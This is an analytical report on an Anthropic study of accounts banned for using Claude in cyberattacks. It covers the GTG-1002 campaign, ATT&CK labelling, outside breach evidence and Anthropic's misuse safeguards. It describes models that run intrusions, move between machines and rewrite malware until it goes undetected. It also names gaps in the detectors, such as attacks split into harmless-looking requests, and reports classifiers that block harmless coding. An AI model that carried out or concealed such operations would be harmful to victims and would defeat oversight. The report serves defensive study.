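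### Thirty techniques and a score of 100

Guru and colleagues gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100, but it used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, similar to dozens of medium-risk accounts. Several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques. The median account used only 16, so an analyst who flagged every account with around 30 would have caught GTG-1002. They would also have flagged dozens of less dangerous accounts, and could not have used the technique count to tell them apart from GTG-1002.

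The comparison may even overstate how much the technique count sets GTG-1002 apart. Anthropic closed several accounts in this case but reports one score and one number of techniques for the group, so it presumably combined their records. Most of the other entries seem to be single accounts. If Anthropic had counted GTG-1002's accounts separately, each might have looked even more ordinary.

The group may not be among the study's 560 malware developers. Anthropic reported in November that the operation relied "overwhelmingly" on open-source testing tools, with little custom malware. MITRE lists the code that the group had Claude write under exploit development (T1587.004), which covers code that takes advantage of software flaws, and does not list malware development (T1587.001). Anthropic has not published its full list of the 30 techniques, but if it labelled the case as MITRE did, the 67.3%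 excludes the study's highest-scoring attacker.

The two organisations do disagree about other labels. MITRE has 26 entries for the campaign, while Anthropic has 30 techniques. MITRE's list omits three techniques that Guru and colleagues name as typical of GTG-1002: remote login with SSH, the exploitation of remote services, and the archiving of stolen data. The first two are lateral movement techniques, and MITRE's list has none. MITRE does mention lateral movement in its description of the campaign, but it files the use of stolen login details inside the victims' networks under Valid Accounts, which belongs to other tactics.

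Anthropic has more detailed records than MITRE, which probably explains some of the difference. Even so, someone working from MITRE's list would conclude that this campaign did not involve lateral movement, the study's strongest marker of a high-risk account.

Technique counts can also mislead defenders. Companies often measure their security by the share of ATT&CK techniques they can detect. A case study of the hacking group Volt Typhoon in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* found that high coverage can hide gaps in how well the detections work.

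### What a single case can show

GTG-1002 alone shows that an attacker can be dangerous without using an unusual number of techniques. Guru and colleagues also write that the agentic parts of the operation explain its high score, and they expect scaffolding to become the main difference between attackers, but one case cannot support either claim.

A score of 100 requires full marks for threat, vulnerability and impact. A state-sponsored group that broke into government agencies would get most of the points for threat and impact however it used Claude. If its members had asked Claude for advice and typed every command themselves, the vulnerability score might have been lower, and investigators might have attributed less of the impact to AI. A 20-point reduction would still have left the group at 80, far above the study's average of 46.8. Autonomy may have made the campaign worse, but the score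 alone doesn't measure by how much.

GTG-1002 also differed from most of the accounts in several ways. Anthropic describes it as well-resourced and professionally coordinated, with many simultaneous targets and other teams ready to take over the access it gained. Any of these could help explain why it was dangerous. Researchers who look for what is special about the most extreme case will always find something, and they need other cases to learn whether that feature matters.

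Guru and colleagues don't report how many accounts built scaffolding or how many of those were dangerous, so readers can't tell how well scaffolding predicts harm. Verizon's earlier version of the data had at most seven accounts at high or critical risk. Suppose all seven had built scaffolding. If only three other accounts had built it too, 70% of the accounts with scaffolding would be dangerous, but if a hundred others had, only about 7% would be.

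Anthropic could measure this with records it already has. For each account that misused Claude Code, it could count how many actions the model took in a row without a new instruction, and check whether the model changed course after an unexpected result. Analysts who did not know the risk scores could do the counting. As with lateral movement, it would be better to compare the results with confirmed break-ins than with ARiES.

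The GTG-1002 case also complicates Anthropic's argument about skill. Guru and colleagues warn about low-skill attackers who can build and operate "expert-level harnesses" (another name for scaffolding), but their detailed example is a professional group with state backing. They have a plausible reason to expect the skill barrier to fall, because the group mostly connected existing tools rather than inventing new ones. Once somebody has built such a framework, less capable people could copy or buy it. The case is an example of what scaffolding can do, but the claim that unskilled attackers can build it needs other evidence.

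Anthropic calls scaffolding a "more durable" sign of danger than the choice of techniques, but scaffolding could become common too. Anthropic warned in November that this way of working could spread rapidly. If it does, scaffolding will no longer distinguish the worst attackers, although it may still make all attackers more dangerous. A group that can attack 30 organisations in parallel is a serious threat even if ten other groups can do the same.

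It is also unclear which part of the system linked the stages. Anthropic writes that the framework used Claude to break complex attacks into smaller tasks, but also that Claude performed specific actions while the framework's "orchestration logic" tracked progress and moved the attack from one phase to the next. Some of that logic may have been ordinary code following fixed rules. If so, the autonomy belonged to the combination of model and software, and a better model with worse software might have achieved less.

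### The proposal to extend ATT&CK

Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add cross-cutting categories to ATT&CK, each of which could apply to techniques from several tactics. An agent that searches for passwords, tries one on a server and then copies the records has used techniques from at least three tactics, so a label for what connects them does not fit under any one tactic.

The table applies the behaviours they mention to the furniture thief and to GTG-1002.

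| Behaviour | Example | Did it happen in the GTG-1002 campaign? |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrating a whole attack | An agent runs the break-in from the first look at the website to the stolen records | Partly. Claude worked in nearly every stage, but people approved the main transitions |
| Choosing targets | The agent picks the wholesaler from among many firms | Not the organisations, which people chose. Claude did choose systems inside the networks |
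| Deciding what to do next | The agent finds a password and decides where to try it | Yes, within stages |
| Acting without human intervention | The thief sleeps through the entire attack | For hours at a time, but not from start to finish |

Anthropic's best example fully fits only one of the four. A yes or no for autonomy would put GTG-1002 in the same category as an agent that chose its own victims and never asked for permission. That category might also include someone who let Claude Code run one network scan unattended. To be useful, the categories would have to show how autonomous an attack was, for example by recording who chose the target and which steps a person approved.

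Reports on this one case appear to differ on whether Claude or a person controlled the download. In its database example, Anthropic lists downloading the results among the actions Claude took autonomously before a person approved the final selection. Guru and colleagues write that a person directed the final download to the attackers' machine. The two descriptions may concern different victims or different steps, but an analyst filling in a field for autonomy would need a rule for such cases.

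MITRE also keeps a separate catalogue called ATLAS, which *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes as covering attacks that target AI systems. An agent that steals from a furniture wholesaler is using AI to attack an ordinary network, which falls within ATT&CK.

### The case for leaving the techniques alone

ATT&CK records what attackers do, whatever tool they use. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) sums up MITRE's approach: AI makes attacks faster and cheaper, but the underlying actions stay the same. When someone logs in to a server with a stolen password, the server records a login whether a person, a script or an agent entered the password, so defenders can cover all three with one detection rule. If each technique had a separate AI version, analysts would have to guess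 whether the attacker was using AI before choosing a label.

New tools can also make attacks look more novel than they are. In a talk listed in MITRE's *ATT&CKcon 6.0*, Brian Donohue of the security firm Red Canary argued that attackers have used largely the same small set of techniques for years, and that new technologies help create an "illusion of change". Anthropic's data are consistent with his argument, since the most common techniques barely changed during the year. Self-spreading programs have also automated attacks for decades, combining several techniques without human help.

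A self-spreading program repeats the steps its author wrote, whereas an agent can change its approach. According to Guru and colleagues, Claude adapted when it came across systems that the attackers had not anticipated. Blocking one route may therefore stop the program but only delay the agent. Adaptation is part of the attacker's behaviour as well as a feature of the tool, so MITRE could record it without abandoning its principle.

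MITRE does not apply the principle strictly. ATT&CK lists Automated Exfiltration (T1020) and Automated Collection (T1119) as separate techniques, defined partly by the absence of manual work. It also has an ID for obtaining AI tools (T1588.007), which MITRE applies to GTG-1002's access to Claude Code.

MITRE's entry for the campaign describes Claude's autonomy mostly in the notes beside the technique IDs. One note describes Claude collecting data without human direction. Another describes servers that let the attackers coordinate several tools and preserve the state of an attack between sessions, which is close to what Anthropic means by scaffolding. MITRE files those servers under Compromise Infrastructure, a technique for taking over other people's systems, so a program that only counts IDs would miss the orchestration. Anthropic's November report does not state that the servers belonged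 to anyone else.

A structured field attached to each campaign would address most of both sides' concerns. Analysts could record how much the model did and where people intervened, without changing the techniques or the detection rules based on them. Someone could then search for all highly autonomous campaigns, which is impossible when the information exists only in prose. However, victims could rarely fill in the field. They might notice commands arriving very quickly, but they cannot see the attacker's instructions to the model. Most entries would come from AI companies reporting on their own models, which would raise the same verification problems as GTG-1002.

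### AI in versions 19 and 20

MITRE has released two major versions of ATT&CK since the one Anthropic used. Version 19, released in April 2026, split Defense Evasion in two and added techniques that involve AI. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* gives their definitions.

| Technique | Definition | Does it require AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Query Public AI Services (T1682) | Using public AI services to research targets and support operations | Yes |
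| Generate Content (T1683) | Creating text, audio, images or video to support an operation | No |
| Social Engineering (T1684) | Persuading people to grant access, disclose information or follow an attacker's instructions | No |

None of these covers orchestration. They describe preparing an attack or deceiving people, and a person could decide every step. MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* (2026) places that technique under Reconnaissance and lists two groups that have used it, APT42 and Kimsuky. MITRE warns that targets cannot see much of this activity, but it still gave the technique an ID. Poor visibility alone would therefore be a weak reason to reject an ID for orchestration.

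MITRE had catalogued GTG-1002 before Anthropic's June study appeared, listing it in version 19 as *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*. MITRE mapped the campaign to existing techniques and to a new one, Generate Content, which it used for Claude's automatic records of the attack. That is a loose fit, because the definition mainly concerns material for deceiving people, such as fake personas and phishing messages. This illustrates how an analyst can assign every action to a category without capturing what was unusual about it.

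In June, Guru and colleagues wrote that Anthropic was in "active conversations" with MITRE about extending the catalogue. MITRE released version 20 on 13 October and announced "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" for company networks, which suggests that some cover attacks on AI systems and others cover attacks that use AI. It also added a campaign entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. The catalogue for company networks grew from 222 to 227 techniques and from 475 to 479 sub-techniques.

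The number of tactics stayed at 15, so MITRE did not make orchestration a separate tactic. Its introduction to the release doesn't mention orchestration or autonomous decisions either. One of the new techniques could still cover part of what Anthropic asked for. That depends on whether its definition requires the model to choose the next step, or only requires an attacker to use AI to perform one. A technique of the second kind would apply equally to GTG-1002 and to someone who asked a chatbot for a single script.

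### Recounting the study in a newer version

The study's figures for Defense Evasion no longer match a tactic in the current catalogue, which splits it into Stealth, for hiding from defenders, and Defense Impairment, for disabling or damaging their tools. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* points out that Stealth kept the old tactic's ID, TA0005, but covers less. If Anthropic repeated its study using version 20 and the results were compared by ID, the share of accounts under TA0005 could fall from 84.4% even if attackers' behaviour had not changed.

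The published figures allow only a rough split of the 84.4% between Stealth and Defense Impairment. About 538 accounts had Claude disguise code, which belongs under Stealth, and about 457 had it help disable or bypass security tools, which mostly belongs under Defense Impairment. Only about 702 accounts used any Defense Evasion technique, so at least 293 did both (538 + 457 − 702). On this mapping, Stealth would cover between 65% and 84% of all accounts, and Defense Impairment at least 55%.

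The split could also change which tactic is most common. Guru and colleagues call Defense Evasion the largest category in the data. Resource Development covers at least 69% of the accounts, because that many used Claude to develop capabilities. If Stealth were near the lower end of its range, Resource Development would overtake it, making preparation the most common aim in the study.

Some technique IDs have also changed. According to Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, the new version reorganises Impair Defenses (T1562), the label given to the 457 accounts. The security site Hermes Codex advises defenders to move rules based on T1562 to a new technique, T1685. Anthropic should be able to convert many of its labels automatically, but a person may need to reread the summaries of some accounts labelled T1562.

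The malware figure should be largely unaffected. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense defines Generate Content to exclude malicious code, which stays under Develop Capabilities whether or not AI wrote it.

The number of techniques per account is less stable. Suppose the furniture thief asks Claude to find out who handles the wholesaler's invoices, then to write the false one. Under version 18, an analyst might record one technique for gathering information about employees and another for phishing. Under version 19, the same two requests could also count as querying a public AI service and generating written content. The thief's total would rise from two techniques to four, so anyone comparing a later study's median with 16 would first have to relabel these 832 accounts.

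## Checking the findings against other evidence

Anthropic collected, labelled and scored the data itself, so outside evidence is a useful check on its conclusions. Verizon made the closest check, comparing the earlier version of the data, which covered 793 accounts, with a list of known malicious software and with its own breach records. Since then, Anthropic has published detailed cases from 2026, and security companies and governments have described a rise in AI-assisted attacks.

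### How unusual the techniques were

Verizon wanted to know whether attackers were using AI to carry out familiar techniques more efficiently or to try ones that few attackers use. MITRE publishes a list of known malicious programs and hacking tools, with the techniques each one uses. For each technique in Anthropic's data, Verizon's analysts counted how many of the listed programs and tools used it, and they considered a technique rarer if the count was lower.

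The median was 55, so half of the observations involved a technique that at least 55 known programs already used. Common examples included disguising files and removing the traces of an attack. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known program or none. One such technique was hiding malware in the firmware that starts a computer, where it can survive reinstalling the operating system.

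These figures are based on observations, so popular techniques dominate them. The calculation used 9,897 observations, and 2.5% of that is about 247. In principle, those could be 247 different rare techniques, each tried once, which would be more than half of the 482 techniques in Anthropic's final data. The accounts may therefore have tried many rare techniques, even though they seldom used them.

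Verizon's calculation probably leaves out malware development. MITRE's software entries mostly describe what a program does on a victim's system, while malware development happens beforehand. If Verizon had included it, it would have counted as a technique with hardly any known programs, and it was common enough to push the rare share well above 2.5% by itself. The calculation also has only 9,897 observations, or 12.5 per account, compared with 16.7 in Anthropic's final version, which is another sign that something is missing.

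A common technique can be difficult. Many known programs can log in to another machine with a stolen password, but an attacker in an unfamiliar network still has to work out which machine is worth the risk. The rarity figures are therefore compatible with Anthropic's claim that AI helps less skilled people do demanding work.

Verizon concluded that AI's main effect so far is to automate and scale up methods that defenders already know how to detect. The rarity figures support the claim that the methods are known, but they don't measure speed or scale. Each observation counts the same whether the attacker took an hour or a month, and whether there was one victim or a hundred.

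Verizon also warned that its assessment might be obsolete by the time the report came out. The account data ended in February 2026, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has since published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, dated 1 December 2026. But a large gain in what models can do might not show up in Verizon's measure. Suppose the furniture thief's agent finds and exploits a flaw in the wholesaler's software that nobody knew about. An analyst would record the exploitation of a software flaw, a very common technique, even though the wholesaler could not have installed a fix. Verizon would also have to record whether each flaw was already public to detect such a change.

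### AI use and trends in breaches

Verizon also compared the help attackers sought from Claude with the ways attackers got into real organisations. The table shows the two most common kinds of AI-assisted initial access. The breach figures exclude cases caused by mistakes or by insiders misusing their access.

| Way in | Share of AI-assisted initial access | Share of breaches, 2025 report | Share of breaches, 2026 report |
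|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 44% | 16% | 16% |
| Exploiting software flaws | 32% | 20% | 31% |

Verizon calls the 32% figure concerning in light of the breach trend, but does not claim that AI caused the rise in exploitation.

Phishing is the first reason for doubt. Attackers sought AI's help with it more often than with exploitation, yet its share of breaches hardly changed. Verizon suggests that AI may help inexperienced groups write competently in their victims' language without fooling more people. AI may also have made fraud against individuals more successful, which would not appear in Verizon's data on organisations. Whatever the explanation, heavy use of AI for a technique did not reliably come with more breaches by that technique.

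The breaches and the account data also overlap by only about eight months. The breaches took place between November 2024 and October 2025, while the account data ran from March 2025 to February 2026. Exploitation had also been growing in Verizon's reports since the 2024 edition.

Meanwhile, organisations were slower to fix known flaws. Verizon tracked the flaws in a US government catalogue of those that attackers are known to exploit:

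| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws the median organisation had to fix | 11 | 16 |
| Share of flaws fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
| Median time to a full fix | 32 days | 43 days |

Slower repairs would give attackers more chances to get in even if they had no AI. About 80% of the flaws that attackers exploited almost every day had also been public since before 2024, so nobody needed AI to discover them.

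Verizon's data also changed, because the company added contributors and collected more information in bulk about large extortion and espionage campaigns. If one group used a single flaw to break into hundreds of companies, and Verizon recorded that campaign more completely than it would have a year earlier, exploitation's share would rise even if attackers' general methods stayed the same. Phishing's share stayed flat at 16 per cent of a larger number of breaches, so the number of phishing breaches rose, but some of that increase comes from better collection.

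Exploitation's share of breaches in Verizon's data rose by 11 percentage points, or about 2,200 of the 20,023 breaches in the comparison. The account data contain about 268 observations of AI-assisted exploitation (32% of 837), so each would have to account for roughly eight breaches to explain the rise. That isn't impossible, since some attackers have dozens of victims. People using other companies' models could also account for some of the rise. But many of the 268 observations may come from people who wrote or tested code and never attacked anyone.

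The comparison would be much stronger if investigators recorded whether the attacker in each breach had used AI. Verizon could then check whether exploitation grew faster among those attackers than among the rest. Victims often can't tell, so for now the breach data show which kinds of attack became more common but provide little evidence about AI's role in them.

### Anthropic's cases from 2026

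Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes individual operations in enough detail to show what the ATT&CK labels leave out, including whether an attack reached a real victim. The table lists the main cyber cases.

| Operator | Targets | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, a Russian-speaking espionage group | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Stole over 300,000 identity records from a North African authority, and email from at least eight organisations |
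| GTG-50014, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | Companies including software providers, an airline and an energy firm | Went from one stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours |
| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates | About 50 companies and government agencies | Found more than a dozen possible new software flaws in one month |
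| GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal actor | Hotel booking and financial platforms, then AI companies | Attacked about 30 AI companies in about four days |
| GTG-50029, one French-speaking political activist | 42 organisations, including political parties and media | Got inside at least 14 of them |

In all of these cases the attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models. The report is therefore evidence of what people could do with widely available models, which the June study also measured.

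The cases support Anthropic's claim that attackers use AI inside victims' networks. In most of them, the model carried out or coordinated parts of the attack. GTG-20006 had the model run commands on victims' systems, collect passwords and move between machines. In one GTG-50014 operation, AI agents did nearly all the work of extracting login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

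GTG-20006 also developed malware during live attacks. Its agents monitored whether security products had detected the malware and, if so, rewrote it until the products no longer detected it. ATT&CK labels do not distinguish this kind of development from preparation before an attack.

But the cases can't show how common such attacks are, because Anthropic picked the most notable ones. They also aren't fully independent of the June study, because Anthropic investigated both. The periods the two reports cover overlap from December 2025 to March 2026, so some of these operators' accounts may be among the 832.

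### Speed, scale and depth

In the September report, Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm attackers caused with AI than they would have without it. It looks for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. The figures for speed and scale are striking, but they cover only attacks that used AI. Measuring uplift also requires an estimate of the harm those attackers would have caused without AI.

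AI made an enormous difference to the three-hour takeover if a similar group without AI usually needs three weeks, but little difference if it usually needs four hours. Anthropic writes that campaigns like these would have required teams of skilled operators a year earlier. This is a judgement by investigators who are well placed to make it, but the report includes no measured times or team sizes for comparison.

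GTG-50020 attacked hotel booking and financial platforms before it turned to AI companies. If it used less AI in the earlier attacks, investigators could compare how many targets it handled per week before and after the change. The comparison would be imperfect, because the group may have improved with practice and AI companies may be easier or harder to attack than its earlier targets.

Counting attempts can also overstate the scale of attacks. The activist tracked 42 organisations and got into at least 14. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the 30 AI companies that were attacked lost anything. Agents let attackers try another target with little effort, so attempts could rise much faster than the number of victims.

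Depth is the hardest of the three to quantify. The best example is a search engine the activist built to expose people linked to a political movement. It combined stolen records with older leaks into tens of millions of rows and let anyone look up a person by name. One person did the work of a software team, and the harm went well beyond the original break-ins. Without AI, the activist might have published the raw files or never finished the project.

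### Less skill or less labour

According to the September report, sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The cases better support a different claim, that attacks need fewer people. The activist worked alone, and GTG-10007's intelligence collection and search for software flaws continued while its operators were away.

It is less clear whether those people lacked skill. GTG-10007 included two undergraduates, but one had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. ShinyHunters was already known for several large data thefts. The activist built a custom scanner and used Claude to exploit an undocumented flaw, which could be the work of a beginner with Claude's help or of a capable programmer. Anthropic does not report what any of them could do before they had AI.

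ShinyHunters provides the best evidence for lower skill. According to Anthropic, operators often gave the model a general goal and let it work out the details of systems they may not have understood. One of them also exposed passwords and the address of a server used in the attacks, a careless mistake for a professional. Even so, the operators knew which data to steal and how to demand money for it.

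### Autonomy and harm

Anthropic ends the June study's argument about warning signs by claiming that orchestration, not technical skill, now separates low-risk from high-risk actors. It relied on GTG-1002 more heavily for this claim than for any other. The September report adds more cases of orchestration but also weakens the claim.

Anthropic wrote in September that autonomy and harm are "separate axes". Autonomy lets an attack go faster and reach more victims at lower cost, but its severity depends on many other things. In several of the most serious cases, a person directed every step, so an analyst who looked only for orchestration would have ranked them too low.

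The September report also suggests that scaffolding is becoming too common to identify the worst attackers. Anyone can download frameworks that provide much of what GTG-1002 built, and Anthropic now writes that the main difference between state groups and smaller criminals is intent.

### Other companies' evidence

Attackers are using other companies' models in similar ways. Eric Loui of the security firm CrowdStrike told a conference in November that the company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly let AI agents make decisions. In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that groups carried out such attacks with older models that anyone can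 download, including those from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

This evidence is useful because the June study could not include people who used open-weight models. It suggests that the live operations Anthropic saw are not limited to Claude. If attackers switch to models that no company can monitor, Anthropic could ban fewer accounts even as AI-assisted attacks rise.

Threat analysts also told Johnson that attackers increasingly write new malware for each operation. This fits the large share of banned accounts used to develop malware. It also supports the study's warning that familiar signs are becoming less reliable, because investigators have long identified groups by the tools they reuse. If the furniture thief used the same program against ten firms, an investigator who had seen it once could connect the other nine cases. If Claude writes a different program for each firm, the investigator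 can't connect the cases that way.

Google's threat analysts and Palo Alto Networks have also described attackers using agents or automating intrusions, and MITRE's October release added the AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. These reports support Anthropic's finding that attackers use AI in live operations. But to show that AI use has shifted from preparation to live operations, a company would have to count both kinds of use in the same way at two different times. CrowdStrike's "dozens" is a single count, and the list of cases may be growing partly because many investigators are now looking for them.

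Demand for security companies' services is another indirect source of evidence. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, reports that some firms can't keep up with a rise in attacks and that AI is being blamed, though not everyone in the industry agrees. Firms could be short of capacity because attacks have increased, because clients are more worried, or because experienced staff are hard to hire.

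### Official evidence from late 2026

The strongest official statement is the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026), in which three of its staff reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents in which attackers misused "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets AI agents test a network's defences. The results ranged from outages to full system compromise.

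The NCSC named specific frameworks, and one called Artex was attracting the most attention. Naming them ties the incidents to AI more firmly than a general rise in breaches could. The frameworks search exhaustively for weaknesses and leave many traces, so victims have a reasonable chance of recognising them. The agency warned that later frameworks may leave fewer traces (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

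Press accounts of the statement give no number of incidents, so the size of the rise is unclear. Some of it could come from better recognition, since a security team that knows what Artex looks like can identify attacks it would previously have recorded as ordinary scanning. But the agency's staff handle incidents directly, and a rise they call marked is probably not due to recognition alone.

Martin (2026) wrote on 22 September, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned that the coming months could bring an unprecedented rise in incidents. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had still not seen exploitation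 rise in step with the discovery of flaws.

These statements can all be true. AI-assisted attacks could have grown from a small base without yet changing the total much. Some attackers may also have switched to agents for attacks they would otherwise have carried out by hand, which would increase the number of AI-assisted attacks but not the total. The agency may also have needed several weeks of reports to see a trend that had begun in September.

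The NCSC agrees with Verizon about the methods. None of the weaknesses in the autumn attacks were new, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. But attackers could now work more quickly, cheaply and persistently. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency similarly expected AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals.

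### Japan's breach reports

The most striking figures are from Japan, where businesses reported 830 incidents of unauthorised access to personal data between 1 and 16 October, compared with 303 in all of September, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The daily average rose from about 10 to about 52. The data come from Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission and exclude financial and telecommunications companies.

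Monthly reports had already nearly doubled before the jump in September and October. The commission received 2,094 reports between 1 April and 16 October, so about 961 arrived from April to August, or 192 a month. In the previous fiscal year it received 1,256, or about 105 a month.

The evidence linking the attacks to AI is much weaker than the evidence for their number. The commission counts reports from businesses, which may never learn what software an intruder used, and Xinhua does not mention AI. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools, while News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses* refers only to concerns about the "possible" use of Chinese-developed AI.

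Shared suppliers could explain part of the surge. Tuoi Tre News' *Data breaches via outsourced services surge in Japan* (2026) describes a private survey that found a sharp rise in breaches through outside services, such as companies that send out email for others. If an attacker breaks into one such company and takes data belonging to 300 clients, and each client files a report, the official count rises by 300. A few such cases in early October would account for much of the jump.

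In that case, an attacker could still have used an AI agent to break into the supplier, but the number of attacks would have grown much less than the number of reports. To separate the two counts, the commission could publish how many distinct intrusions led to the 830 reports. Investigators would then have to look for signs of AI in a sample of those intrusions, and preferably in a sample from the spring as well.

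### The FBI's warning about Artex

The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups are using Artex, Martin notes. The warning was about automated attacks on energy, manufacturing and telecommunications companies, according to coverage Johnson cites.

The FBI's warning ties the attacks directly to AI, and the FBI has access to victims and intelligence that private companies lack. The warning is less useful for measuring a trend, because the FBI issues warnings to get organisations to protect themselves and can do so as soon as it knows of a few serious attacks.

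| Official evidence | What it measured | How firmly it ties the rise to AI |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC statement, 24 November | Incidents involving AI attack frameworks | Firmly, but the size of the rise is unclear |
| Japan's count, 1 to 16 October | Businesses' reports of unauthorised access | Weakly, because the count does not record attackers' tools |
| FBI warning about Artex | Use of one AI attack framework by criminals and state-sponsored groups | Firmly for those attacks, but a warning is a poor measure of a rise |

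### How the study's claims fare

The outside evidence is much better at testing what attackers can do with AI than at testing the study's percentages.

| Claim in the June study | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers use AI inside victims' networks | Supported | CrowdStrike and Anthropic's later cases describe live attacks |
| Familiar signs of a dangerous attacker are less reliable | Partly supported | Analysts see more malware written for a single operation |
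| AI lets less skilled people do advanced work | Partly supported | The cases show savings in labour more clearly than a lack of skill |
| Orchestration separates high-risk from low-risk attackers | Partly contradicted | People directed every step of several very serious attacks |
| Scaffolding is a durable warning sign | Partly contradicted | Attackers of every class can now download it |
| 67.3% of the accounts developed malware | Not tested | Breach data do not record what attackers asked a model to do |
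| The share at medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% | Not tested | Nobody else uses Anthropic's score on comparable accounts |

The NCSC's evidence on skill is mixed. The agency says the tools inside the frameworks give typical attackers nothing they could not get before, which suggests that AI mostly saves them time. But it also describes the frameworks as "an uplift in capability", because they search more thoroughly and learn from failure immediately. A framework that keeps trying may help an attacker who would have given up after the first failed attempt as much as extra skill would.

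The attacks of autumn 2026 do not confirm the rise from 33% to 56%. The study ended in March, and the NCSC says the increase in attacks began in September. Many of the later attackers also used open models or bought access from illegal resellers. Anthropic's forecast that more attackers would use AI for live operations appears to have been correct, but that does not show that the scores behind it were measured consistently.

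OpenAI and Google could test the malware figure fairly easily by applying Anthropic's labelling rules to the accounts they banned for cyber misuse over the same twelve months. This would show whether two-thirds is typical or particular to Claude. A large difference would need careful interpretation, since each company attracts different users and catches them in different ways. Similar results from all three would be the first independent evidence that attackers mainly want AI for malware development.

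## Acting on the findings

When Anthropic closes an account, the user keeps whatever Claude has already produced, so an attacker who finished writing malware before the ban can still use it. Anthropic has therefore tried to catch misuse earlier, but security professionals make many of the same requests as attackers, so stricter filters also block the professionals.

### Catching misuse before a ban

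The table lists the changes that Guru and colleagues describe. The second and third columns are inferences from how each one works.

| Change | What it can catch that a later ban cannot | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking prohibited requests as they arrive, on the most capable models | Ransomware or a tool for mass data theft, before the user receives it | An attack split into requests that each look harmless |
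| Classifiers and probes aimed at techniques linked to high risk scores | Work inside a victim's network, while there is still time to warn the victim | Steps the attacker carries out without Claude |
| Signals of multi-step autonomous activity | A chain of actions that look ordinary one at a time | An attack that a person directs step by step |

Probes read a model's internal activity, so they may pick up misuse that the wording of a request hides. In June, Anthropic was still developing the signals of autonomous activity. These signals should be most useful against operations like GTG-1002's, which split each attack into small tasks. But honest programmers also leave coding agents running for hours, so whether autonomy is suspicious depends on what the agent is doing.

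Detectors aimed at high-scoring techniques inherit the score's weaknesses, including its possible circularity. Lateral movement is still worth looking for, but the new detectors will complicate any repeat of the study because they will find more lateral movement even if attackers' behaviour stays the same.

### Keeping records long enough to see a pattern

A detector needs a record of earlier actions to recognise a chain of them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, so checking each conversation and discarding it at once is not enough. The company began keeping data for 30 days with Fable 5, a model released in June 2026. Many banks and other regulated businesses found this hard to accept.

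In September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards as a compromise. Customers can keep the records in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems search recent activity for signs of serious misuse, including stolen login details, and send any alerts to the customer. No Anthropic employee has to read them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer then has to staff the alert queue.

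A large bank can do that, and it knows better than Anthropic which of its employees should run attack tools. But the arrangement depends on the customer being honest and attentive. It could also leave Anthropic's investigators with fewer cases from large companies, which would change the mix of accounts in any later study. The system was not yet generally available at the start of December.

### The same request from either side

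Suppose the furniture wholesaler hires a security tester, who asks Claude whether a flaw in the firm's web shop would let an outsider in. This kind of work is called dual-use because the thief could send the same request word for word. Only the tester has the owner's permission, but nothing in the request proves it.

A dispute in June showed how hard it is to decide what to allow. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners. Three days later the US government put export controls on both, after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

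Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, said the prompts were designed to support defensive work. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted the argument that removing this ability would make the model worse at fixing bugs and checking patches. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) largely agrees, calling the behaviour routine defensive work, but the company still trained a new classifier to block it.

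Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

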